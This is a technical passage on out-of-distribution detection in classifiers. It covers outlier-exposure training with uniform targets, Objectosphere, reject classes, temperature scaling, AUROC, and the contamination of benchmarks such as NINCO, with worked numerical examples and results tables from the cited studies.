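$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')\right]$$

The first part is the log loss on a known-class example x with label y. The second part, weighted by λ, is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution u and the scores p on an outlier x′. This cross-entropy equals KL(u‖p) plus the constant ln K.

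In terms of the logits, the loss on one outlier is

$$\ln\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{o_i} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} o_k.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to the logit $o_j$ is the score $p_j$, and the derivative of the second is 1/K. The gradient for each logit is therefore $p_j - 1/K$. Training moves logits against the gradient, so it lowers the logit of any class that scores above 1/K and raises the others.

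Suppose K = 4 and an outlier produces logits of 4.57, 0, 0 and 0, which give scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The gradients are 0.97 − 0.25 = 0.72 for the first class and 0.01 − 0.25 = −0.24 for each of the others. A step of size 1 changes the logits to 3.85, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. The top score falls to 0.925, the other scores rise to 0.025, and the loss drops from 3.46 to 2.79. The lowest possible loss is ln 4, or 1.39, and reaching it takes many more steps.

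A real update changes the network's weights instead of moving the logits directly, and the same weights process every other input. The update may even out the scores on outliers the network has never received, or reduce its confidence on known classes. The formula doesn't determine the size of either effect.

### Generated and collected outliers

No collection of outliers covers everything a classifier might receive. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed generating outliers close to the known data. In a two-dimensional example, a network trained with 100 outliers scattered over a square 100 units wide remained overconfident in areas near the known classes. When the 100 outliers came from a square 40 units wide, the network was confident only around the known data. Vernekar and colleagues later showed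 that outliers placed just outside the data can leave a classifier confident in distant regions.

To produce images, Lee and colleagues trained two more networks alongside the classifier. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real known-class examples. They trained the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, which keeps them close to the known data, and that the classifier scores almost uniformly, which keeps them away from typical examples. They also trained the classifier to give uniform scores to the generator's images.

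They tested the trained classifiers on photographs of scenes, with a cut-off that accepted 95% of known-class images. The share of scenes flagged as unfamiliar rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 46.3% to 98.9% for a classifier of house numbers. However, they chose the training settings using 1,000 images from each out-of-class dataset and reported the best test result for each method, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic even though the classifiers never trained on the scenes.

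Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used large collections of real data instead. They briefly fine-tuned a trained classifier on the combined loss, with λ = 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The outliers for small images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of pictures from the web. Those for larger images came from ImageNet's full set of about 22,000 classes, minus the usual 1,000, and those for text were sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives the average AUROC over many kinds of test input, with the top score as the signal.

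| Known classes | Ordinary training | After outlier training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| 365 kinds of scene | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 subjects | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Questions, 50 types | 0.821 | 0.993 |

Hendrycks and colleagues also ran Lee and colleagues' generator without adjusting its settings to each test set. The generator raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, while further training on collected images raised it to 0.972. For CIFAR-100, the three values were 0.672, 0.693 and 0.779. Real images clearly worked better in this comparison, though a generator tuned to the task might have narrowed the gap.

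The variety of outliers seems to matter more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on outliers from 10 of the CIFAR-100 classes, its average precision, a measure of detection, was 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and adding more classes made little difference. Detection was also almost as good with only 50,000 of the 80 million web pictures. Known-class images with added noise were poor outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

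Outliers can also be too easy to distinguish from known inputs. Before cleaning, the Wikipedia sentences differed superficially from the known texts, so the network could reduce its loss by learning those differences. Making the sentences more like the known texts improved detection considerably. In a separate experiment, giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest test inputs but slightly worsened detection of noise.

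### How close the scores get to uniform

In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult report entropies, which measure how close the scores are to uniform, unlike the AUROCs above. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the outliers, and tested it on inputs from other collections. Their Entropic Open-Set loss is the combined loss above with equal weight on every example. Their Objectosphere loss adds to this a penalty on the network's internal features.

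The table shows normalised mean entropy and the mean length of the feature vector that enters the final layer. Entropy is normalised on the assumption that the paper uses natural logarithms.

| Training | Entropy, digits | Entropy, unseen classes | Feature length, digits | Feature length, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.14 | 94.9 | 32.3 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 0.02 | 0.86 | 50.1 | 1.5 |
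| Objectosphere | 0.02 | 0.88 | 76.8 | 2.2 |

Outlier training raised the mean normalised entropy on classes absent from training most of the way to that of uniform scores, and the network remained confident about digits. But the results varied between inputs. With Objectosphere, the standard deviation on unseen classes was so large that at least one input must have had a normalised entropy below 0.6.

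Hendrycks and colleagues also measured the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on an equal mix of known-class and out-of-class images, counting every answer on the out-of-class images as wrong. Outlier training reduced the gap from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and from 22.3 to 4.8 for house numbers. They had already applied temperature scaling to both versions of each classifier, so the improvement came from outlier training.

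They also found that the choice of measure matters after this training. For the network with 200 ImageNet classes, replacing the top score with the cross-entropy to uniform raised the mean AUROC from 0.922 to 0.955 and the AUROC on random noise from 0.765 to 0.971. The top score does not depend on how the rest of the total is divided among the other classes, whereas outlier training evens out all 200 scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found little difference between such measures on ordinary classifiers, which are not trained to even out the smaller scores.

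### Controlling the size of the features

If the final layer has no bias terms, a feature vector z of length zero makes every logit zero, so the scores are uniform. A long z at right angles to every class's weight vector has the same effect.

That second solution is fragile. Suppose two classes have weight vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions, and an outlier has a feature vector of length 50 at right angles to both. Its scores are (0.5, 0.5). If a slightly different outlier has a feature vector of the same length but 3 degrees closer to one of the weight vectors, its top score is 0.995. If the feature vectors had length 2, the same change in angle would raise the top score only to 0.55.

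Objectosphere rules out the fragile solution by adding this term to the loss, multiplied by a weight of its own:

$$\begin{cases}\max(\xi - \lVert z\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{for a known-class example}\\ \lVert z\rVert^2 & \text{for an outlier}\end{cases}$$

The loss now penalizes outliers for any feature length above zero and known-class examples for any length below the chosen minimum ξ. Dhamija and colleagues prove that, without bias terms in the final layer, the loss on an outlier is lowest only when z is zero.

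In the digit experiment, most of the improvement came from the uniform target. Dhamija and colleagues set the cut-off so that 1% of characters from Devanagari, a script used for Hindi, would pass as digits. The ordinary network then accepted and correctly labelled only 7.8% of real digits. A reject class raised this to 75.3%, the uniform target to 95.8% and Objectosphere to 96.6%. Objectosphere mainly lengthened the feature vectors of the digits and didn't shorten those of unseen classes any further.

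The extra penalty may help more on other kinds of data. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) applies both losses to Raman spectra, which identify substances by how they scatter light. With the uniform target alone, 2.37% of known-class results were inconclusive at a cut-off that let no unfamiliar spectrum through. Objectosphere reduced this to 0.26%, but it requires developers to choose two more settings, the minimum length and the weight of the penalty.

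### What outlier training estimates

Bitterwolf and colleagues (2022) used the mixture formula described earlier to compare outlier training with two alternatives, a reject class and a known-or-unknown classifier. The known-or-unknown classifier estimates only r(x), the probability that an input comes from the known classes, and not the ordinary prediction p(y|x).

The weight λ acts as the assumed ratio of outliers to known-class inputs. The earlier wolf example corresponds to λ = 1. Lowering λ to 0.5 raises r(x) from 0.2 to 0.33 and the ideal score for "dog" from 0.45 to 0.52. The classifier's apparent uncertainty therefore depends partly on the λ its developers chose.

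The ideal top score after outlier training is

$$\frac{1}{K} + r(x)\left[\max_y p(y|x) - \frac{1}{K}\right],$$

which is high only if the input seems familiar and one class stands out. This can rank inputs differently from r(x) alone. With ten classes, an ambiguous input with r(x) = 0.9 and a largest p(y|x) of 0.4 has a top score of 0.37. An input with r(x) = 0.5 that could only belong to one known class has a top score of 0.55, although it is more likely to be an outlier. If test outliers resemble training outliers, r(x) alone is the better signal. If they don't, the estimate of r(x) may be badly wrong, and the ordinary prediction offers some protection.

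A reject-class network can reproduce these scores by dividing its reject score equally among the known classes, but the reverse isn't always possible. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin, with poker chips as training outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side should get uniform scores, which are also the target for poker chips. Training toward uniform scores therefore can't separate the two, but a reject class or a known-or-unknown classifier can.

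To compare the methods, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them with the same network design and schedule, using images from OpenImages, a large collection, as outliers. The table shows the percentage of out-of-class images that each method accepted as familiar when it accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The known-or-unknown classifier shares all but its final layer with an ordinary classifier. The mean covers seven test sets, including house numbers and CIFAR-100 but not OpenImages.

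| Method and signal | New OpenImages pictures | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Mean of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, top score | 63.7 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 53.0 |
| Uniform target, top score | 3.5 | 9.6 | 54.1 | 15.2 |
| Reject class, reject score | <0.1 | 2.4 | 72.0 | 18.8 |
| Reject class, top known-class score | 1.7 | 7.5 | 55.2 | 16.5 |
| Known-or-unknown classifier, r(x) | <0.1 | 4.7 | 77.5 | 19.6 |
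| Known-or-unknown classifier, r(x) times largest p(y\|x) | 0.6 | 8.6 | 58.8 | 16.0 |

The averages are close, as the theory suggests they should be. They are better than the results on difficult images because two of the seven sets are artificial noise, which is easy to detect after outlier training. Training with the uniform target still accepted more than half of the CIFAR-100 images. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the average share of out-of-class images accepted was 67.6% for ordinary training and between 31% and 35% for the methods based on the uniform target, the reject class or the known-or-unknown classifier.

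Earlier studies had found that reject classes did worse than uniform targets. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers, the version with a reject class flagged none of the scene photographs, while the version with a uniform target flagged 10.5%. But they used only the reject score as the signal. That score depends heavily on the training outliers, and house numbers are a narrow set. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that reject classes did worse, even with varied outliers. These results give only a weak reason to prefer uniform targets for detection, and the choice of outliers and signal seems to matter more.

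### Transfer to new kinds of outlier

Lee and colleagues also tested whether training on one dataset of outliers helped the classifier flag outliers from other datasets. The table shows the percentage of out-of-class images flagged, again with a cut-off that accepted 95% of known-class images.

| Known classes | Training outliers | Test images | Ordinary training | Outlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
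| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | House numbers | 13.7 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Scenes | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | ImageNet objects | 13.6 | 9.9 |

A house-number classifier trained to give uniform scores to photographs of objects also recognised scenes as unfamiliar. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained to give uniform scores to house numbers detected them almost perfectly, but became slightly worse at detecting every other test set except random noise. Lee and colleagues suspect that house numbers don't cover the kinds of images in the other test sets. The network could satisfy the loss by learning to give uniform scores to pictures of digits, which doesn't help it with a photograph of a bedroom. The CIFAR-10 network without this training was unusually weak, with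 an AUROC below 0.5 on scenes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to better networks.

The outliers' similarity to the known classes also affects how well the training works. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier with letters as outliers protected it against photographs, but training it with photographs did not protect it against letters. Letters contain the same kinds of strokes as digits, so the network has to learn finer distinctions to separate them, whereas a crude rule is enough to separate digits from photographs.

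Hendrycks and colleagues found better transfer. After training with web pictures as outliers, their house-number classifier improved from an AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998 on icons and emojis, and from 0.979 to nearly 1 on photographed letters and other characters. The house numbers are also colour photographs, which may be why ordinary pictures were useful outliers. The classifier already detected these inputs very well before outlier training, so it was unlikely to do badly afterwards.

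The training improved detection least for out-of-class inputs that resemble the training classes. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the AUROC on 69 other kinds of scene rose only from 0.615 to 0.631. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.754 to 0.757, even though the average over all test sets rose by 0.148. A developer who looked only at the average would expect far more improvement on new objects like these than the training provides.

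### Accuracy on known classes

The extra loss hardly reduced accuracy in these experiments, though it could have, because the same weights are trained for two aims. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was 80.1% accurate after ordinary training, 81.4% with generated outliers and 80.6% with house numbers as outliers. The classifiers in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison were between 95.1% and 95.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, with or without outliers, except for one alternative method at 94.1%.

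Hendrycks and colleagues measured an error rate of 5.16% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 5.27% after brief further training on outliers. Training with outliers from the start reduced the error rate to 4.26%. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that outliers may help a network learn better features, although their own gains were too small to establish this.

These figures partly reflect the choice of the weight λ, since Hendrycks and colleagues picked values that had a negligible effect on accuracy. Their results show only that a suitable weight exists. Accuracy also doesn't measure loss of confidence. In the digit experiment, outlier training more than tripled the mean entropy on known digits, though the entropy stayed very low.

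Another risk is that the training outliers include images of known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their web pictures, but other photographs of dogs and trucks probably remained, and the loss would have pushed their scores toward uniform. If images like a given dog photograph are a tenth as common among the outliers as among the known examples, then with λ = 1 and ten classes, the score for "dog" that minimizes the loss falls from 1 to 0.92. "Dog" still gets the highest score, so accuracy would not reveal the problem.

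### Keeping training and test outliers apart

When a test takes its outliers from the same source used in training, the result depends at least in part on how well the classifier learned that source. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, the known-or-unknown classifier accepted fewer than 0.1% of new OpenImages pictures but 77.5% of CIFAR-100 images. Duplicates had been removed, so none of the OpenImages test pictures had appeared in training, but the test still did not show how the classifier would perform on other sources. The network had probably learned to recognise differences in style between CIFAR-10 and OpenImages, and CIFAR-100 images have the same style as CIFAR-10 images.

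Two results for CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on CIFAR-100 show that the source of the training outliers can matter a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.933 with web pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, while Bitterwolf and colleagues raised it only from 0.896 to 0.900 with OpenImages. Both CIFAR datasets contain images from the Tiny Images collection, so the first classifier had probably trained on outliers that looked like the CIFAR-100 images and showed similar objects. The two studies also processed their images differently, so the source may not account for the whole difference. The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images, and later results with other collections may not match the original ones.

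A sound split separates whole groups of classes, not just individual images:

1. Sort the out-of-class inputs into broad groups, such as fish, furniture and flowers.
2. Assign some groups to training, others to choosing λ and any other settings, and the rest to the final test.
3. Remove known classes from all of them.
4. Take the known classes and at least one test set from the same source, so that style alone can't reveal which inputs are unfamiliar.
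5. Add a test set from a source that played no part in training, and report its results separately.

Dhamija and colleagues came close to this with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. They split the broad categories of CIFAR-100 in half, trained with one half as outliers and tested on the other. All the images came from the same original collection, so the classifier couldn't gain much from differences in style. With the cut-off set so that 1% of the unseen images exceeded it, the uniform target raised the share of known images that the classifier accepted and labelled correctly from 23.4% to 35.0%, and Objectosphere raised it to 36.0%. Multiplying the scores by the feature length raised it to 43.3%, but that uses information from outside the K scores.

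They then tested the same networks on images of house numbers, which came from a different source and resembled none of the training outliers. The uniform target, which had helped with new classes from the same collection, now did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 42.8% compared with 46.0%. Objectosphere reached 50.7%.

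## Benchmarks: does score spread separate unknown from known classes?

A classifier that ignores its input and always returns 1/K for each of its K classes gets a perfect result on a test for uniform scores. Its normalised entropy is 1 for a cactus, which belongs to an unseen class, but also for a dog, which belongs to a known class, so its scores don't separate the two.

A trained classifier can pass in a similar way if its developers divide every logit by a large constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Suppose K = 4, and the logits are (4, 0, 0, 0) for a known-class input and (3, 1, 0, 0) for an out-of-class input. The table shows the effect of dividing by 10.

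| Input | Temperature | Top score | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | 1 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Out-of-class | 1 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Known class | 10 | 0.33 | 0.988 |
| Out-of-class | 10 | 0.30 | 0.994 |

Both inputs now have nearly uniform scores. Division keeps the logits in the same order, so every predicted class stays the same, and so does accuracy. For a large temperature T, normalised entropy is approximately

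$$1 - \frac{V}{2T^2 \ln K},$$

where V is the variance of the K logits. Developers can therefore bring the entropy of every test input as close to 1 as they like by raising T, without any further training. This is why benchmarks compare out-of-class inputs with known ones instead of looking at out-of-class inputs alone.

### AUROC on a small example

Suppose four known-class inputs have normalised entropies of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and three out-of-class inputs have 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The out-of-class input at 0.20 has higher entropy than two of the known inputs, the one at 0.50 than three, and the one at 0.80 than all four. The out-of-class input is therefore higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie counts as half, and the classifier that always returns 1/K ties on every pair, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

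AUROC depends only on the order of the values. Rescaling all seven entropies to lie between 0.98 and 1, or between 0 and 0.02, would leave it at 0.75. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that scores on unseen classes are close to uniform.

Temperature can still change the AUROC because it can change how inputs rank against each other. For example, two inputs with logits of (5, 5, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have top scores of 0.50 and 0.71. Dividing the logits by 10 changes the top scores to 0.31 and 0.29, so the input tied between two classes now ranks as more likely to be from a known class. At high temperatures, ranking by top score is nearly the same as ranking by the difference between the largest logit and the average logit.

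Many papers also report a miss rate, the share of out-of-class inputs that a detector accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. In the small example, a cut-off that accepts all four known inputs also accepts two of the three out-of-class inputs.

### Spread compared with other detectors

Top score and entropy use only the K scores. Logit-based detectors also use the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. One takes the largest logit, and another, the energy score, takes $\ln\sum_k e^{o_k}$. Both treat low values as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Feature-based detectors use the feature vector that enters the final layer. For example, the Mahalanobis distance measures how far this vector lies from the nearest class average, giving less weight to directions in which the training data vary more.

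*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* ranks 22 such measures. It mainly uses a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on other images and then adapted to the known classes. It sorts the out-of-class datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the known images in the feature space of a separate model. Because many measures perform similarly, it reports groups of measures that a statistical test can't distinguish from the best one. The table lists the measures that appeared most often in those groups.

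| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified known inputs | Top score, generalised entropy, learned confidence | Top score, generalised entropy |
| Near out-of-class inputs | Largest logit, energy | No consistent leader |
| Mid out-of-class inputs | Energy, similarity to class averages, distance to class boundaries | Failure to reconstruct the features from typical patterns |
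| Far out-of-class inputs | Similarity to class averages, distance to class boundaries, nearest training examples | Mostly the part of the features outside the usual patterns |

Measures of spread are the best way to find a classifier's mistakes on known classes, but they are seldom the best way to detect inputs from unseen ones. Part of the reason may be that the comparison leaves out inputs from known classes that the classifier got wrong, so a measure gets no credit for flagging them. This exclusion is fair for measuring detection of unseen classes, but a deployed system would benefit from catching those mistakes too.

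The ranks also don't show how far behind the measures of spread were. The out-of-class datasets contained scenes, textures and house numbers, not classes held out from the same collection, so even the results for the near group provide little evidence about cases like wolves and dogs.

Choosing a detector in advance is also difficult. The same analysis tried to predict a shortlist of detectors from how tightly a network's training features cluster by class. For a different convolutional network, the best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best of all 22 detectors than the strongest single fixed choice did. But each shortlist contained about eight detectors, and developers would still have to find the best one. Random shortlists of the same length did worse than the predicted ones on these networks, but about as well on 47 ImageNet models.

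The training recipe also matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and no detector was best on all of them.

Averaged over all the detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38) and fell slightly above that (−0.08). Most of the less accurate networks were adversarially trained, so the rise may be due more to that training than to accuracy itself. AUROC rose steeply for the top score and generalised entropy, and it hardly fell afterwards for generalised entropy. It fell much more for some detectors that clip or rescale internal features.

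Krumpl and colleagues connect the decline to strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images. Such regularisation narrows the range of the largest logits and makes known and out-of-class inputs overlap more. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found a more encouraging pattern on NINCO, their hand-checked test set, where the miss rate for the top score fell roughly in line with gains in accuracy. But they compared networks of different designs, some pretrained on far more data, so accuracy was not the only difference between them.

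They also found the top score surprisingly hard to beat consistently. For almost every network, the best detector used the network's internal features, but most of the eleven methods they tested helped some networks and not others.

### Long lists of similar classes

When many classes are similar, a classifier can spread its scores widely on an image from a known class because it can't tell which of those classes the image shows. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason that the top score works poorly for detecting unknown classes when the list of known classes is long.

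Suppose a classifier has 1,000 known classes, 20 of which are similar breeds of dog. A photograph of a dog produces a logit of 10 for each of the 20 breeds and 0 for every other class. A photograph of an object from an unseen class produces a logit of 9 for one known class and 0 for the rest.

| Photograph | Top score | Normalised entropy | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dog, uncertain breed | 0.05 | 0.44 | 10 |
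| Unseen object | 0.89 | 0.16 | 9 |

Top score and entropy both wrongly rank the dog as the more unfamiliar photograph. The largest logit gets the order right because it doesn't fall when other breeds also have high logits. However, the example favours the largest logit, and all three measures would fail on an unseen object with a logit of 11.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on networks trained on a cleaned version of the full ImageNet collection, with its thousands of classes. The test images showed species that were supposed to be missing from those classes. For a convolutional network, the mean AUROC was 0.546 with the top score and 0.632 with the largest logit. For a vision transformer, the figures were 0.537 and 0.619. The largest logit was better for both networks, but neither measure did well.

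The improvement was greater for classifiers that can assign several labels to one image. These classifiers make a separate yes/no decision about each class, so a street photograph can correctly get a logit of 5 for both "car" and "person". Applying softmax to those logits gives each class a score of at most 0.5, as if the image were ambiguous. On the PASCAL VOC image collection, replacing the top softmax score with the largest logit raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.909 and cut the miss rate from 82.3% to 35.6%.

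*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes but have only one label. The classifiers were much less certain about these photographs than about other images from known classes. Measures of uncertainty separated these photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

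### Near and far inputs

In Hendrycks and colleagues' species test, results also depend strongly on the kind of unseen class. The table gives AUROCs for the convolutional network.

| Unseen species | Top score | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 0.401 | 0.483 |
| Fish | 0.406 | 0.555 |
| Mammals | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Plants | 0.684 | 0.758 |
| Protozoa | 0.729 | 0.816 |
| Microorganisms | 0.763 | 0.824 |

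The average is 0.546, but individual values range from 0.401 to 0.763. The known classes include many animals, so an unseen frog probably has more close relatives among them than an unseen microbe does.

AUROCs below 0.5 mean that the network usually gave unseen amphibians higher top scores than it gave images of its own classes. Score spread across similar known classes could explain this, but so could a fault in the test set. The test set is the Species collection, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found many of ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Most of those are probably on the longer list too, so some of the amphibians may have been known.

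NINCO gives cleaner evidence about near inputs because people checked every image. Even the best detector in the study, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of donuts as known. It often confused the seals with the known class "sea lion", the spiders with barn spiders and the donuts with bagels.

People may also struggle with the fur seals and spiders, but few would mistake a donut for a bagel. A vision transformer trained on a longer list of classes that included "fur seal" labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly, so a network can evidently learn the distinction when its training requires it.

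Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of artificial images that any detector should easily reject, such as plain black, white or grey ones. Each set is a separate check, which a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of the images. These checks matter in practice because a broken or covered camera can produce a black image.

Measures of spread often did better here than more elaborate detectors. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the top score flagged every black, white and grey image, while the Mahalanobis distance accepted all of them. The top score failed another check, accepting 60.5% of the images in it. Three leading feature-based methods each failed several checks on at least 21 of the 26 networks. A detector that works on photographs of unseen animals may therefore still fail to flag an image from a covered lens. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the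 number of failed checks separately, because an average over many datasets could hide them.

### Known classes hidden in the test set

The contamination that led to NINCO varied widely between collections. The table shows the share of each collection's images that contain a known ImageNet class, estimated from 400 random images each, excluding unclear ones.

| Collection of supposedly unseen classes | Images showing a known class |
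|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the larger percentages could be off by about 5 points either way, which hardly matters for figures above 50%.

Contamination limits how well even a perfect detector can score. If 57% of the test images show known classes and look like ordinary known images, a cut-off that accepts 95% of known images also accepts about 54% of the test set. This gives a miss rate of about 54% even if the detector rejects every image that is really out-of-class. Its AUROC will be about 0.72 instead of 1.

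Known-class images in a test set also hide differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed them from their Species sample, a vision transformer's miss rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with the top score and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance, the better detector. For Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

NINCO's average miss rate doesn't estimate how often a classifier will fail in use, because Bitterwolf and colleagues chose its 64 classes by hand to be varied and difficult. They recommend publishing results for each class, which lets developers check the classes that matter for their application. For an app that identifies seals, the 98% matters far more than the average.

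### An example with scanned documents

A different mistake can put an entire known class in the out-of-class group. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found that a test of networks that sort scanned documents by type had treated memos as unseen, even though the networks had trained on them.

One detector, which measures how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off, had an AUROC of 0.326. Detectors of this kind learn what is typical from the training documents, which included the memos. So they scored memos as more typical than new documents from the other known classes, which counted as an error in the test.

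To correct the test, Balachandran removed one document type at a time from the training data and trained five networks without it. The table shows mean AUROCs. The last column is for a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both known and unseen types, which a real detector wouldn't have.

| Type treated as unseen | Response to switching off parts | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest training examples | Linear classifier with labels |
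|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo, but used in training | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memo, properly held out | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |
| Form | 0.891 | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.967 |
| Résumé | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.992 |
| Scientific document | 0.818 | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.959 |

These detectors use internal features rather than scores, but the same problem would affect a test of score spread, because a network trained on memos should give "memo" a high score when shown one. After the correction, all the detectors worked fairly well, and the simple Mahalanobis distance was usually at least as good as the more elaborate method.

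The last column suggests a way to find this mistake without retraining. If a linear classifier trained with labels separates the two groups almost perfectly but every ordinary detector has an AUROC below 0.65, the supposedly unseen class may have been in the training data. Balachandran tried this rule on 52 artificial cases built from four image networks. It flagged 18 of the 20 deliberate leaks and one of the 32 clean cases. This is promising, but the cases were not independent and the work is a single-author preprint.

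The detectors can also fail on a real class that is close to a known one. A second experiment used newsgroup posts, with Mac hardware as the held-out subject. The detectors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60, and even the linear classifier with labels reached only 0.882. The collection also has a group about PC hardware, which probably explains much of the difficulty.

### Class frequencies as the reference

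If the known classes are not equally common, a detector can measure how far the scores lie from the class frequencies instead of from uniform. Jiang and colleagues proposed this replacement in 2023. Writing $\pi_k$ for the frequency of class k, the distance becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{\pi_k},$$

which equals the usual distance from uniform when every $\pi_k$ is 1/K. A small distance suggests that the classifier has found nothing in the input to move it away from the frequencies, so the detector flags the input as unfamiliar.

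The table returns to the classifier trained on 80% trucks, 10% dogs and 10% cats.

| Scores for truck, dog, cat | Distance from uniform | Distance from class frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.46 | 0 |
| (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| (0.97, 0.015, 0.015) | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two rows have identical entropy, and only the distance from the class frequencies separates them.

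The drawback is that the detector can rate an input as unfamiliar when the classifier confidently picks a very common class. In the last row, the classifier is 97% sure of a truck, but its scores are only 0.13 away from the frequencies, so the detector rates the input as less familiar than the tie between truck and dog in the third row. Even complete certainty about a truck gives a distance of only 0.22. The problem is smaller when no class is very common, because a confident answer is then far from the frequencies whichever class the classifier picks.

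Most standard benchmarks can't show which reference works better. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have equal numbers of training images per class, and ImageNet comes close, so the two distances are equal or nearly equal. A useful comparison needs unbalanced training data and should report results for common and rare known classes separately. Otherwise, a detector that rejects many images of a rare class, such as trucks, could still look good on average if it accepts nearly all images of common classes, such as dogs and cats.

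### Whether these detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues object to using score spread to detect unknown classes at all. Spread reflects uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, not whether it belongs to any of them. An ambiguous image from a known class can produce spread-out scores, and an image from an unknown class can produce a high score for one known class. Across 14 ImageNet networks, the top score and similar measures missed more than 60% of inputs from unknown classes on average.

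Training a network to separate its known classes doesn't require it to learn features that separate those classes from everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. Measures of score spread have the same limit, because the scores are computed from those features.

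To estimate how much of the failure comes from such overlap, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and out-of-class images. For difficult unseen classes, its AUROC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect 1, even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet images. They call this shortfall irreducible error, but it is only an upper limit on that error, because a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

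Li and colleagues examine several proposed remedies and find that none removes the basic problem:

- **Ensembles and similar methods.** Disagreement between plausible networks shrinks as the known-class training set grows, although a cactus doesn't become any more familiar. In one experiment with three classes, more training data made detection worse.
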